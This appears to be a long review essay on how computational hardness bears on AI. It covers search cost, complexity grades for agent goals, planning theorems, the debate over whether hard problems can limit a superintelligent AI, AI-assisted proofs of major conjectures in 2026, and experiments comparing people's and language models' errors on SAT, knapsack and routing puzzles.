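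Pass tried this on 12 school mathematics problems with a small reasoning model, using the first line of the correct solution as the prompt. Even this correct first step was not a reliable hint, as it had positive value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of cost for only six of the problems. In five of those six, it initially made the right answer less likely and helped only because the model then needed less thinking to reach it.

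This method requires the result in advance, so it can measure how hard a known solution was to find but cannot predict how hard an unknown one will be to find. Pass has another version that replaces the known result with a checker, but its median is infinite if more than half of the runs fail. If each run in the ten-step example stops after ten steps, the median is infinite for both the path with a 35% chance of success and the path with a 1-in-26,000 chance. The 20th percentile separates them, since it is ten steps for the easier path and infinite for the harder one. A fixed percentile makes the measure practical because it ignores rare successes, but a hard goal may have only rare successes.

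### When to stop looking

Search cost also bears on whether an agent will keep pursuing a goal. Achille and Soatto consider an agent that pays for each step and must decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. They use a rule from the economist Martin Weitzman, who studied how to choose among closed boxes that cost money to open and contain unknown prizes. If every attempt takes $t$ steps at a price of $\lambda$ each and succeeds with probability $p$, and success is worth $V$, the rule is to continue as long as

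$$V > \lambda \, \frac{t}{p}$$

The right-hand side is the search cost multiplied by the price of a step. Suppose the goal in the ten-step example is worth $100 and each step costs one cent. The easier path has an expected cost of 29 cents, so the agent should keep trying until it succeeds. The path with the unlikely idea has an expected cost of about $2,580, so the agent should not start it.

An agent that followed this rule would persist with some goals and abandon others that it valued just as much. To predict which goals it would abandon, an observer would need to know the agent's own estimate of $p$, which may be wrong. If the agent believed it had a 1-in-10 chance of thinking of the unusual idea, it would expect to spend about $2.58, and would keep searching until it had failed often enough to lower its estimate and stop. Achille and Soatto conclude that a practical agent must learn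 to forecast both the cost of an attempt and its chance of success.

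## Complexity classes as grades for goals, and what hardness theorems say about limits

Nobody can calculate in advance how much search most practical goals will require, but a rough grade would be easier to assign. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose one in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* to help regulators and developers decide how closely to supervise an AI agent. They rate agents on autonomy, generality, effect on the environment and the complexity of the goals they can pursue. Goal complexity has six levels, and footnotes link four of them to complexity classes.

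| Level | What the agent can do | Suggested link |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | nothing, since it has no goal and is not an agent | none |
| GC.1 | pursue a single goal fairly directly | P |
| GC.2 | pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | none |
| GC.3 | break a goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | NP |
| GC.4 | balance and order many subgoals, some of them difficult | NP |
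| GC.5 | all of this, and also create its own goals and interpret vague ones | undecidable problems |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets GC.2 because it has one aim, winning, which takes a complex sequence of moves. ChatGPT-3.5 gets GC.3. Waymo's driverless car gets GC.4 because it has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort.

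### Why the levels do not match the classes

Every problem in P is also in NP, so a link to NP does not separate GC.3 from GC.1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may have meant NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. But the number of subgoals does not determine whether a problem is NP-hard. Sorting a million names by repeatedly splitting the list in half creates about a million subgoals, yet sorting is in P. Satisfying a Boolean formula is a single goal, but SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be satisfied, is NP-complete and therefore NP-hard.

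The classes also apply to infinite families of problems, not to agents as the levels do. The essayist Gwern Branwen notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that determining who will win from a given Go position is a PSPACE problem, possibly harder than anything in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If a problem's class decided the agent's grade, AlphaGo would rank above ChatGPT-3.5 instead of below it. Even that comparison would be doubtful, because the class describes Go on boards of every size, and AlphaGo plays on only one size.

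Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worry that people will struggle to judge whether an agent with complex goals is doing what it should. NP is a poor label for such goals, since a solution to an NP problem comes with a certificate that is easy to check. One of their examples of a complex goal, choosing the right interest rate for a national economy, has no such certificate.

No agent can earn the top level, GC.5, by solving an undecidable problem, because by definition no program gives the right answer for every instance of one. Unlike agents at lower levels, GC.5 agents can invent goals and interpret vague instructions. But a vague instruction is not yet a problem in the complexity-theory sense, because nothing specifies which answers are right.

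### The complexity of planning

Complexity theorists have classified planning more directly. In propositional planning, $n$ true-or-false facts describe the world. Each action requires some facts to hold and changes others, and the planner must get from a starting state to a goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

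A plan can be too long to serve as a certificate. For example, an agent might have to turn on a row of switches that all start off. It can turn on a switch only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those switches off. Three switches take seven actions, and 20 switches take 1,048,575. Following such a plan needs little memory, because the agent only has to track the current state.

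Bylander also found easier cases. If no action requires a fact to be false or makes a true fact false, the planner can take every available action until nothing new becomes true. This takes polynomial time, although finding the shortest plan is still NP-hard. The switches are difficult because each step undoes earlier ones.

The difficulty of planning also depends on what the agent can see. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that choosing the best actions in an environment with chance events is P-complete if the agent always sees the current state. If it sees only part of the state and has a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete. A blind agent will usually do worse, but its plan is a list of actions, whereas a plan that uses observations may need a branch for every sequence of observations. These results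 measure time against the length of a full list of states. Since $n$ facts allow $2^n$ states, the result for agents that see everything does not conflict with Bylander's.

Safra and Tennenholtz, in *On Planning while Learning*, studied agents that do not know how their environment works but have a list of ways it might work. In one of their examples, a doctor needs a plan that will stabilise a trauma patient whichever of several possible injuries the patient has. Some actions help to identify the injury, but an action that helps with one injury might make another impossible to treat.

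If the injury fully determines how the patient responds, each injury leads to exactly one course of events, so a plan for ten injuries needs at most ten branches. Safra and Tennenholtz proved that when the list of possibilities is short enough and the plan does not take too many steps, a successful plan has a short description that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a successful plan is NP-hard even if the list has only one possibility. They suggest that a person could propose plans while a computer checks them and reports where they fail.

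In 2000, Michael Wooldridge asked more generally whether any agent could succeed at a given task in a given environment. He proved that this question is PSPACE-complete, both for tasks that require reaching a certain state and for tasks that require avoiding one. Paul Dunne, Michael Laurence and Wooldridge later found that its complexity depends heavily on the setting. For tasks that require reaching a state, the question is undecidable if the number of actions is unlimited and the environment can respond to the agent's whole history. It can be answered in polynomial time if the environment has an explicit list of states and responds only to the current one. A goal's GC level therefore does not determine the problem's complexity class, since the same simple goal can lead to problems anywhere from P to undecidable.

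### Goal depth and failure rate

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's ability with two numbers, a goal depth $n$ and a failure rate $\delta$. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve one of these goals half the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 10% achieves it at least 45% of the time.

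Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent must have learned how its environment works. Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to some other state. An observer who sees only how the agent would act on various goals can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent must press a button 100 times and can choose between two goals, that a light comes on at most 30 times or that it comes on more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. By offering the choice again with numbers other than 30, an observer can find the number at which the agent switches goals, which is close to the average number of times the light comes on in 100 presses.

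If $P$ is one half, the behaviour of an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 101 reveals $P$ to within about 0.075. An agent with a failure rate of 90% must reach depth 901 to give the same guarantee. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on goals that concern only the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Their theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state and that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules.

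The result implies that an agent cannot be good at deep goals in an environment it cannot learn to predict, which is a limit set by knowledge rather than computing time. But depth is a poor measure of difficulty. Flipping 100 light switches in order has a depth of 100, while eventually finding a proof that P and NP differ has a depth of 1. The failure rate is also uninformative for impossible goals, because even the best possible agent has no chance of success, so every agent meets the standard.

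### Can hard problems confine an AI?

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hardness theorems limit what even a superintelligent AI could do. He writes that no one can prove theorems about intelligence because, unlike hardness, it has no technical definition. If P and NP differ, no program, however clever, can efficiently solve every instance of problems such as planning the shortest delivery route. Adams thinks such problems are common enough to constrain AI systems, just as they constrain people. Engineers could also use hard problems to constrain AI systems on purpose, as cryptographers do when they make an attacker solve one to read a message without the key.

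Gwern's essay is a reply to earlier arguments of this kind, including one by the writer Ramez Naam. Its main objection is that practical goals seldom require an exact solution to the worst instance. Researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest. Planning problems can also be far easier than their complexity class suggests. One program translated a satellite-planning problem with 989,250 possible actions into a SAT formula, then found a plan in 14.5 seconds without backtracking.

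An AI also doesn't have to escape exponential growth to outperform people, who face the same growth. Gwern calculates that the leading chess program of 2016 had an expected score of about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. In business or war, a modest advantage on each decision could likewise add up to a large one.

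A result from October 2026 limits how far approximation can help. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and if P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage. This limit applies to the worst case, and a program may come much closer to the maximum on the networks that people actually want to divide.

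Cryptography is a better example for Adams because its designers choose the problem instances. Adding 20 random bits to a key makes an exhaustive search about a million times as long, which cancels out a million-fold increase in the attacker's computing power. But a hard problem limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach its goal, and Gwern points out that intelligence agencies have many ways around encryption, such as stealing keys, bugging hardware and exploiting software faults.

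In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues used a hardness theorem to argue that engineers cannot feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. They imagined an engineer who has examples of how people behave in various situations and wants a program within a given length limit that matches human behaviour somewhat more often than chance. They proved that no efficient method can find such a program in general, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

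Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. A method that could handle examples from any source would have to learn to imitate a cipher, whose designers try to make its output look random, but human behaviour is far more regular. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies of particular learning systems, which may suit some kinds of data much better than others.

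### Is mathematical discovery inherently hard?

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, make a similar argument about finding proofs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that even deciding statements about only the addition of whole numbers takes more than exponential time in the worst case. Rabin warned in 1974 that even short statements would often have proofs too long to be practical. Dean and Naibo use the difficulty of the general problem to measure how hard it is to find proofs, and conclude that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions.

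Dean and Naibo recognise that mathematicians care about particular statements, which may be easier or harder than the general case. They therefore examined three questions that computers helped resolve: one about Boolean algebras (1996), one about Pythagorean triples (2016), and one about sets of points (2024), the last using a language model. In each case, the program relied on what they call brute force, generating and testing candidates with little guidance from the mathematics of the question.

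All three results also had a simple logical form called $\Sigma_1$, which means they state that there is a number $n$ with a certain property that a program can easily check. If such a statement is true, testing 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it.

Many famous conjectures instead have the form "every number $n$ has a certain property", called $\Pi_1$, or a more complicated one. Testing numbers one by one can refute a $\Pi_1$ statement but never confirm it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, can be put in this form. Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to the claim that every whole number $n \ge 1$ satisfies

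$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$ and $H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$. For $n = 12$, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. However many numbers pass the test, a larger one might fail.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, Dean and Naibo later wrote that they knew of no automated system that had resolved a significant open question of this form. They accepted that enough successes on the questions people care about could make their argument obsolete. They also cited theorems about what transformers can compute as a sign of limits in principle, but the best-known of these theorems apply to models that write no intermediate steps.

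### The proofs of autumn 2026

Dean and Naibo's examples of substantial open questions include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AI has since helped to solve both. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one.

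On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in about a day. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson describes followed three days later.

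Alpöge and Claude do not seem to have used brute force in Dean and Naibo's sense. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered it towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

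The proof does resemble the older brute-force results in length, with written versions running to more than 250,000 pages. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to extract and explain the proof's ideas.

Alpöge's role makes the Riemann hypothesis weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. OpenAI's October release of more than 370 results is better evidence. Torres cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt. The results included the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years to prove.

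These successes could be misleading if AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers this a reasonable suspicion about earlier results. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. P versus NP is just as famous and remains open, so the successes do not show that AI can solve every major problem.

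The undecidability theorems still hold, because they concern an algorithm that must decide every statement. The new proofs undermine Dean and Naibo's premise that the difficulty of this general problem measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians choose to study. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and Dean and Naibo had concluded that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of such problems, though they could reply that it was still hard, since the proof took an expert and a powerful AI system months of work.

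The hardness theorems gave no indication of when the proof would come, and according to Yudkowsky, human forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week before Alpöge's announcement.

### Logical form and the difficulty of finding a proof

Statements with the same logical form can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove. "For every whole number $n$, the product $n(n+1)$ is even" is a $\Pi_1$ statement, and it has a one-line proof, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Fermat's Last Theorem is also $\Pi_1$, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

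Statements with a more complicated form are not always proved later, either. Written out directly, the Unique Games Conjecture states that for every required level of accuracy there is a method of converting formulas that works on every formula. This has more layers of "for every" and "there is" than the Riemann hypothesis, but AI proved the conjecture first.

A $\Sigma_1$ statement is not necessarily easy either. As Dean and Naibo acknowledge, "this conjecture has a proof from the standard axioms" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement. Testing numbers by brute force cannot confirm the Riemann hypothesis, but a program that checked every possible proof in order of length would eventually find one if one exists. The logical form guarantees that this search would then end, but it puts no useful limit on how long the search would take. If each line of a 17-million-line proof offered only two possibilities,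 there would be $2^{17{,}000{,}000}$ candidates of that length, a number with more than five million digits.

Alpöge and Claude could find a proof because they treated some of those candidates as more likely than others. The amount of search needed depends on what the searcher knows, so it describes their achievement better than logical form or a complexity class does, though only in hindsight.

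## Experiments on people and models with puzzles of known hardness

Researchers can measure the hardness of a small puzzle before an experiment by having a computer find every solution and recording how much work a solver needed. They can't do this for a famous conjecture, because nobody knows how much search a proof will take until someone has found it. Psychologists and AI researchers have used small puzzles to test whether people and language models make more mistakes where theory predicts more work.

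A good experiment varies a puzzle's computational hardness while keeping its size and appearance as constant as possible. A longer puzzle takes more reading and gives more chances to make a mistake, regardless of how hard its logic is. If a puzzle looks familiar, a person or model may guess the answer from how similar puzzles usually turn out.

### Where random formulas are hardest

Many of the experiments use random 3-SAT, in which each clause rules out one of the eight ways of setting its three variables. A random assignment therefore satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8, and a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has on average $2^n(7/8)^m$ satisfying assignments.

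Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, gave people formulas with five variables, which allow 32 choices of values. Random formulas of this size have on average 8.4 satisfying choices if they have 10 clauses, 1.3 if they have 24, and 0.3 if they have 35. With 10 clauses, a solver soon finds a choice that works. With 35, a wrong guess quickly leads to a contradiction, so the solver can rule out many choices at once. Formulas in between take the most work, because few or no choices satisfy them and a contradiction may not appear until most of the variables have values.

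For five variables, half of all random formulas are satisfiable at 4.8 clauses per variable. As formulas grow, this halfway point approaches 4.267, and the change from nearly always satisfiable to almost never becomes more abrupt. Researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with statistical physics. (The average number of satisfying choices falls to one only at 5.19 clauses per variable, because a minority of formulas with many solutions pulls it up.)

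Verma points out a flaw in comparing formulas with different densities (numbers of clauses per variable). Suppose someone never searches, and just answers "possible" when there are few clauses and "impossible" when there are many. They will be right in both easy regions and wrong about half the time in the middle, which is the same pattern a solver who struggles with hard instances would produce.

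### Knapsacks, routes and light bulbs

Complexity theory describes idealised computers, and *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, a review of work on human decisions, notes that nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the theory applies to people.

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight instances, with two attempts of up to four minutes at each. They graded the instances using an algorithm that tries every group of $k$ items as a starting point and then fills the remaining capacity with the items that have the most value per unit of weight. An instance's grade is the smallest $k$ that leads to the best packing.

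For example, suppose the limit is 10 kg and there are three items. One weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, and the other two weigh 5 kg and are worth $7 each. Starting from nothing, the algorithm takes the $9 item because it has the best ratio, and then nothing else fits. If it starts with one of the $7 items, it adds the other and reaches $14, so the grade is 1.

People found the best packing in 37% of attempts, compared with about 10% for random search. Their success rate ranged from 3% on the hardest instance to 74% on the easiest. It fell as $k$ rose, but also as the number of items rose, so this experiment did not fully separate hardness from size.

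A more lenient standard would have changed the ranking. People's packings were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, and people came closest to the maximum on the instances where they were least likely to reach it (the correlation was 0.84, though over only eight instances). Those who found the best packing seemed not to realise it, which makes sense because the goal has no easy certificate, since a packing alone does not prove that every other packing is worse.

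Franco and colleagues then held size fixed. They recruited 24 people for the formulas and 23 for a route-planning task, and took knapsack results from an earlier experiment. Each clause appeared as a light bulb with three switches, and people had to decide whether any setting would light every bulb. In the other two tasks, people judged whether a route through all the cities could stay within a given length, and whether a knapsack could reach a given value. Half of the instances of each problem lay near the threshold where instances change from mostly possible to mostly impossible.

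| Problem | Size | Instances per person | Time limit | Average accuracy | Effect of being near the threshold (log-odds) | Variation in accuracy explained by instance complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 64 | 110 s | 87% | −1.58 | 17% |
| Route | 20 cities | 72 | 40 s | 85% | −2.10 | 74% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 72 | 25 s | 83% | −1.33 | 47% |

An effect of −1.58 means that the odds of a right answer near the threshold were about a fifth of the odds elsewhere. Someone who answered 95% of the other formulas correctly would answer roughly 80% of these correctly. People also spent longer on instances near the threshold, by about 16 seconds for formulas and 5 for routes. This suggests that they weren't answering from the number of clauses alone, which would take no longer near the threshold. When Franco and colleagues allowed for the effect of the threshold,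 the number of clauses had no clear effect on accuracy.

The last column of the table uses a measure called instance complexity, which is the distance between the puzzle's target and the best achievable result. A route limit is hard to judge if it is just above or just below the length of the shortest route. For a formula, the measure is the smallest number of clauses that any choice of values leaves unsatisfied, divided by the number of variables. Instance complexity explained much less for formulas than for routes, perhaps because every satisfiable formula scores zero, however many solutions it has. In all three problems, people did better on satisfiable instances that had more solutions.

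Density can be calculated directly from a formula, but measuring instance complexity requires first solving the puzzle or a harder version of it. A computer can do this in laboratory experiments, where the puzzles are small enough for people to attempt. However, instance complexity, though the more precise measure, cannot be used to predict how hard an unsolved problem will be.

Instance complexity also affected people's accuracy and search on impossible instances. If people had tried candidates one by one until time ran out, all impossible instances of the same size should have been about equally hard. Franco and colleagues conclude that people use reasoning to exclude whole groups of candidates.

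Proving that something is impossible was not especially hard for people. They did worse on satisfiable formulas than on unsatisfiable ones, and there was no clear difference with routes and knapsacks. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) tested this comparison again with 20 people, who each judged 56 knapsack instances in a brain scanner. They call it "proof hardness", because a "yes" has a certificate that is easy to check and a "no" generally does not. Average accuracy was 78%. The odds of a right answer near the threshold were about a third of the odds away from it, but whether the right answer was "yes" or "no" made no measurable difference (0.02 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.30). Late in the solving period, hard instances produced more activity in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate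 cortex, which belong to a network that earlier studies had linked to mental effort.

This is a weak test of whether proof length matters to people. With six items, as in the earlier knapsack task, there are only 64 possible sets, so even a complete proof of impossibility is short. The comparison also groups all impossible instances together, regardless of how long their shortest proofs are.

Letter sequences provide evidence on a different measure, $Kt$, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a test that Hernández-Orallo helped to create in the 1990s, in which people continue a sequence and $Kt$ sets the difficulty. One item at difficulty 9 is a, d, g, j, and the next letter is m. An item at difficulty 12 is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a sequence that runs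 backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

People's success fell as $Kt$ rose, and their scores correlated with their results on IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo calls the results preliminary and gives neither a sample size nor a correlation coefficient. The sequences he prints also grow from four letters to ten as they get harder, so people may have found the longer ones difficult partly because they had more to keep in mind.

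### Language models and random formulas

Hazra and colleagues tested five language models on about 5,000 random formulas with up to ten variables, presented as restaurant orders. In the search version, a model had to name dishes that would satisfy every diner or say that this was impossible. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with very few or very many clauses, but their accuracy dropped to about 10% in the hard region between. Including worked examples in the prompt did not help.

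Near the threshold, a model that answered "impossible" to every order would have been right about half the time. A score of 10% therefore suggests that the models were mostly proposing menus that did not work. Like people, they did better on satisfiable formulas with more solutions.

The fifth model, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones, and its accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. Its chains of thought resembled a solver's search: it set a variable, followed the consequences and backtracked after a contradiction. It still made mistakes in the hard region, often failing to find a choice of values that satisfied the formula. It was almost perfect on 2-SAT, the version with two conditions per clause, which is in P.

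Other experiments require only a yes-or-no answer on whether a formula is satisfiable, which makes accuracy harder to interpret. *SATBench* (2025) turned formulas into word puzzles and found that models averaged 67.3% on hard satisfiable puzzles but 39.3% on hard unsatisfiable ones. It suggests that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because a model has to consider every combination. But a model that tended to answer "satisfiable" when it couldn't solve a puzzle would produce the same gap. With equal numbers of both kinds, average accuracy is 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

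Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found this leaning in most of 12 models. They generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. A conventional solver made the most guesses near 4.26 and fewer on either side. Most of the language models were nearly always right at 3.5, where almost every formula is satisfiable. They were nearly always wrong from 5.0 upwards, where almost none is, even though the solver needed fewer guesses there than near 4.26. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o1 were the clearest exceptions, but even they did not reproduce the solver's pattern.

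Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable version, made by reversing one condition, replacing one variable, or deleting one clause. To remove the advantage of always giving the same answer, they gave a model a point only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" therefore scores zero, and guessing at random scores 25%.

Most models did well with five or ten variables. At 25 variables, most of the models without long chains of thought scored below 20%, although their ordinary accuracy was still about 50%. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but the 35% is based on only about a fifth of its runs because the rest timed out. On 2-SAT, it still did well at 50 variables. This is consistent with 2-SAT being in P and the other problem being NP-complete, though 2-SAT clauses are also shorter, and a random 2-SAT formula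 becomes contradictory at only about one clause per variable.

The pairs test whether a model detects the one detail that decides the answer, but not whether longer proofs make some unsatisfiable formulas harder for it than others.

### The same density, but longer proofs

*Beyond Clause Count* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) proposed that proof complexity might explain which impossible formulas language models fail on. It tested models on Tseitin formulas, the odd-and-even puzzles whose shortest proofs vary in length with the shape of a network. Models did much worse on some kinds of network than on others, even when the formulas had the same number of clauses. But according to Verma, the number of variables, the length of the text and the number of conditions per clause also varied between the kinds, so any of these could have caused the difference.

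Verma makes a stricter comparison between ladders, which have short proofs, and random networks (mostly expanders), which need long ones. Both produce formulas that are always unsatisfiable, with about 2.67 clauses per variable and at most three conditions per clause. The match is close but not exact, because the corners of a ladder produce eight clauses with only two conditions each.

The solver Glucose ran into more conflicts on the random networks than on the ladders, and the gap widened as the formulas grew. The average number of conflicts was 3.3 times as high with about 12 variables, 3.6 times with 24, 10 times with 36 and 51 times with 60. If proof length also determines how hard a formula is for language models, they should do better on the ladders.

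Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each judged the same 243 formulas: 60 from each of four families, and three pigeonhole formulas. Answers with no clear verdict counted as wrong. The table shows their accuracy alongside the solver's median number of conflicts on formulas with about 24 variables (12 for the pigeonhole formulas).

| Family | Solver conflicts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral |
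|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, unsatisfiable | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder, unsatisfiable | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Dense random 3-SAT, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole, unsatisfiable | 7 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Sparse random 3-SAT, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on ladders than on random networks and Mistral did 17 points better, as the theory predicts, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. The combined gap was 1.7 points, indistinguishable from zero. Verma had decided in advance that support would require a gap of at least 20 points in two of the three models, with statistical backing, and lower accuracy on formulas that gave the solver more conflicts. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, accuracy was slightly higher on those with more conflicts (a correlation of 0.15), so no model met the full standard.

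The dense random formulas were almost the easiest for the solver but among the hardest for every model. Density therefore correctly predicted the models' difficulty with these formulas, while solver conflicts did not, but density cannot explain the large gaps between ladders and random networks. The clearest overall difference was between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Mistral was an exception only because it gave no verdict on 58% of the satisfiable ones.

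#### Renaming the variables

A second test changed only a formula's appearance. Verma took five pigeonhole formulas and made 15 new versions of each by renaming the variables at random and shuffling the clauses and the conditions within them. For the workshop's timetable, this would be like renaming the jobs and slots and listing the rules in another order. The shortest resolution proof stays the same length because each step of the old proof translates into one step of the new one.

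Llama 3.3 had classified all five original formulas correctly, but it was right about only 6.7% of the shuffled versions. Llama 4 had got all five wrong, and shuffling helped it with only one of them. Llama 3.3 may have relied on the standard layout of a pigeonhole formula, having learned in training that such formulas are unsatisfiable. To check, Verma gave the models satisfiable formulas that looked like pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly classified 19% of them as unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of similar random formulas. This 17-point difference supports the explanation but is smaller than the 25 points Verma had required. Llama 4's error rates on the two kinds of formula were almost the same.

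#### Do models write more when proofs are longer?

Verma also counted the tokens in each response, because a model might put more effort into formulas with long proofs and still get them wrong. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens for random networks and 557 for ladders. Llama 4 wrote slightly less for random networks than for ladders, and Mistral showed no clear difference.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, wrote far more but was no more consistent. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its median was 8,385 for random networks and 9,998 for ladders. In a follow-up with larger formulas and twice the limit, the medians were 19,976 and 17,889, a difference that chance could explain. The model used the most tokens on dense random formulas, which were easy for the solver. With the lower limit, it ran out of tokens on all 28 of these that it answered and was right about only 3.6% of them. These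 counts cover only the text that a model wrote, not all the computation behind it. They also do not show that a model used its tokens badly, since it may have little reason to think longer about a formula that needs a long proof if more thinking would not help.

#### How far the result reaches

The 51-fold difference applies to formulas with about 60 variables, but the accuracy results come from formulas with only 12 to 30. At 24 variables, the solver ran into fewer than four times as many conflicts on random networks as on ladders. Verma used small formulas because the models would have failed on nearly all the larger ones, leaving no difference to measure. A stronger model that could handle 60 variables might still do worse on the random networks.

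The models also gave only verdicts, so a correct answer could be a guess. The three models in the accuracy test date from 2024 and 2025. A fourth, gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas, and Verma left it out of the main analysis.

Proof length should matter more when models must write out a proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on this task and reports that Tseitin formulas were difficult for them as well as for solvers. A model sees many small clauses, with no indication that together they impose rules about odd and even numbers. On one problem, OpenAI's o3 returned an empty proof, with a note that the problem was too complex to resolve within the given constraints. These results fit the theory, but models could also fail because they never notice the odd-and-even pattern, whatever the proof length.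 Separating these explanations would require Verma's comparison between ladders and random networks, with a checked proof as the required answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Franco and colleagues found that hardness predicted people's errors in three problems, whereas Verma found that it did not predict language models' errors. However, they measured hardness differently. On either of Verma's networks, it is possible to select links so that every point but one has the right number, which breaks exactly one clause. Every formula in both families is therefore one clause short of being satisfiable, so a ladder and a random network with the same number of variables are equally hard by the definition of instance complexity. They differ in how long it takes to prove that no selection satisfies every clause, which none of the experiments on people varied. Neither group of researchers makes this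 comparison, but it follows from their definitions.

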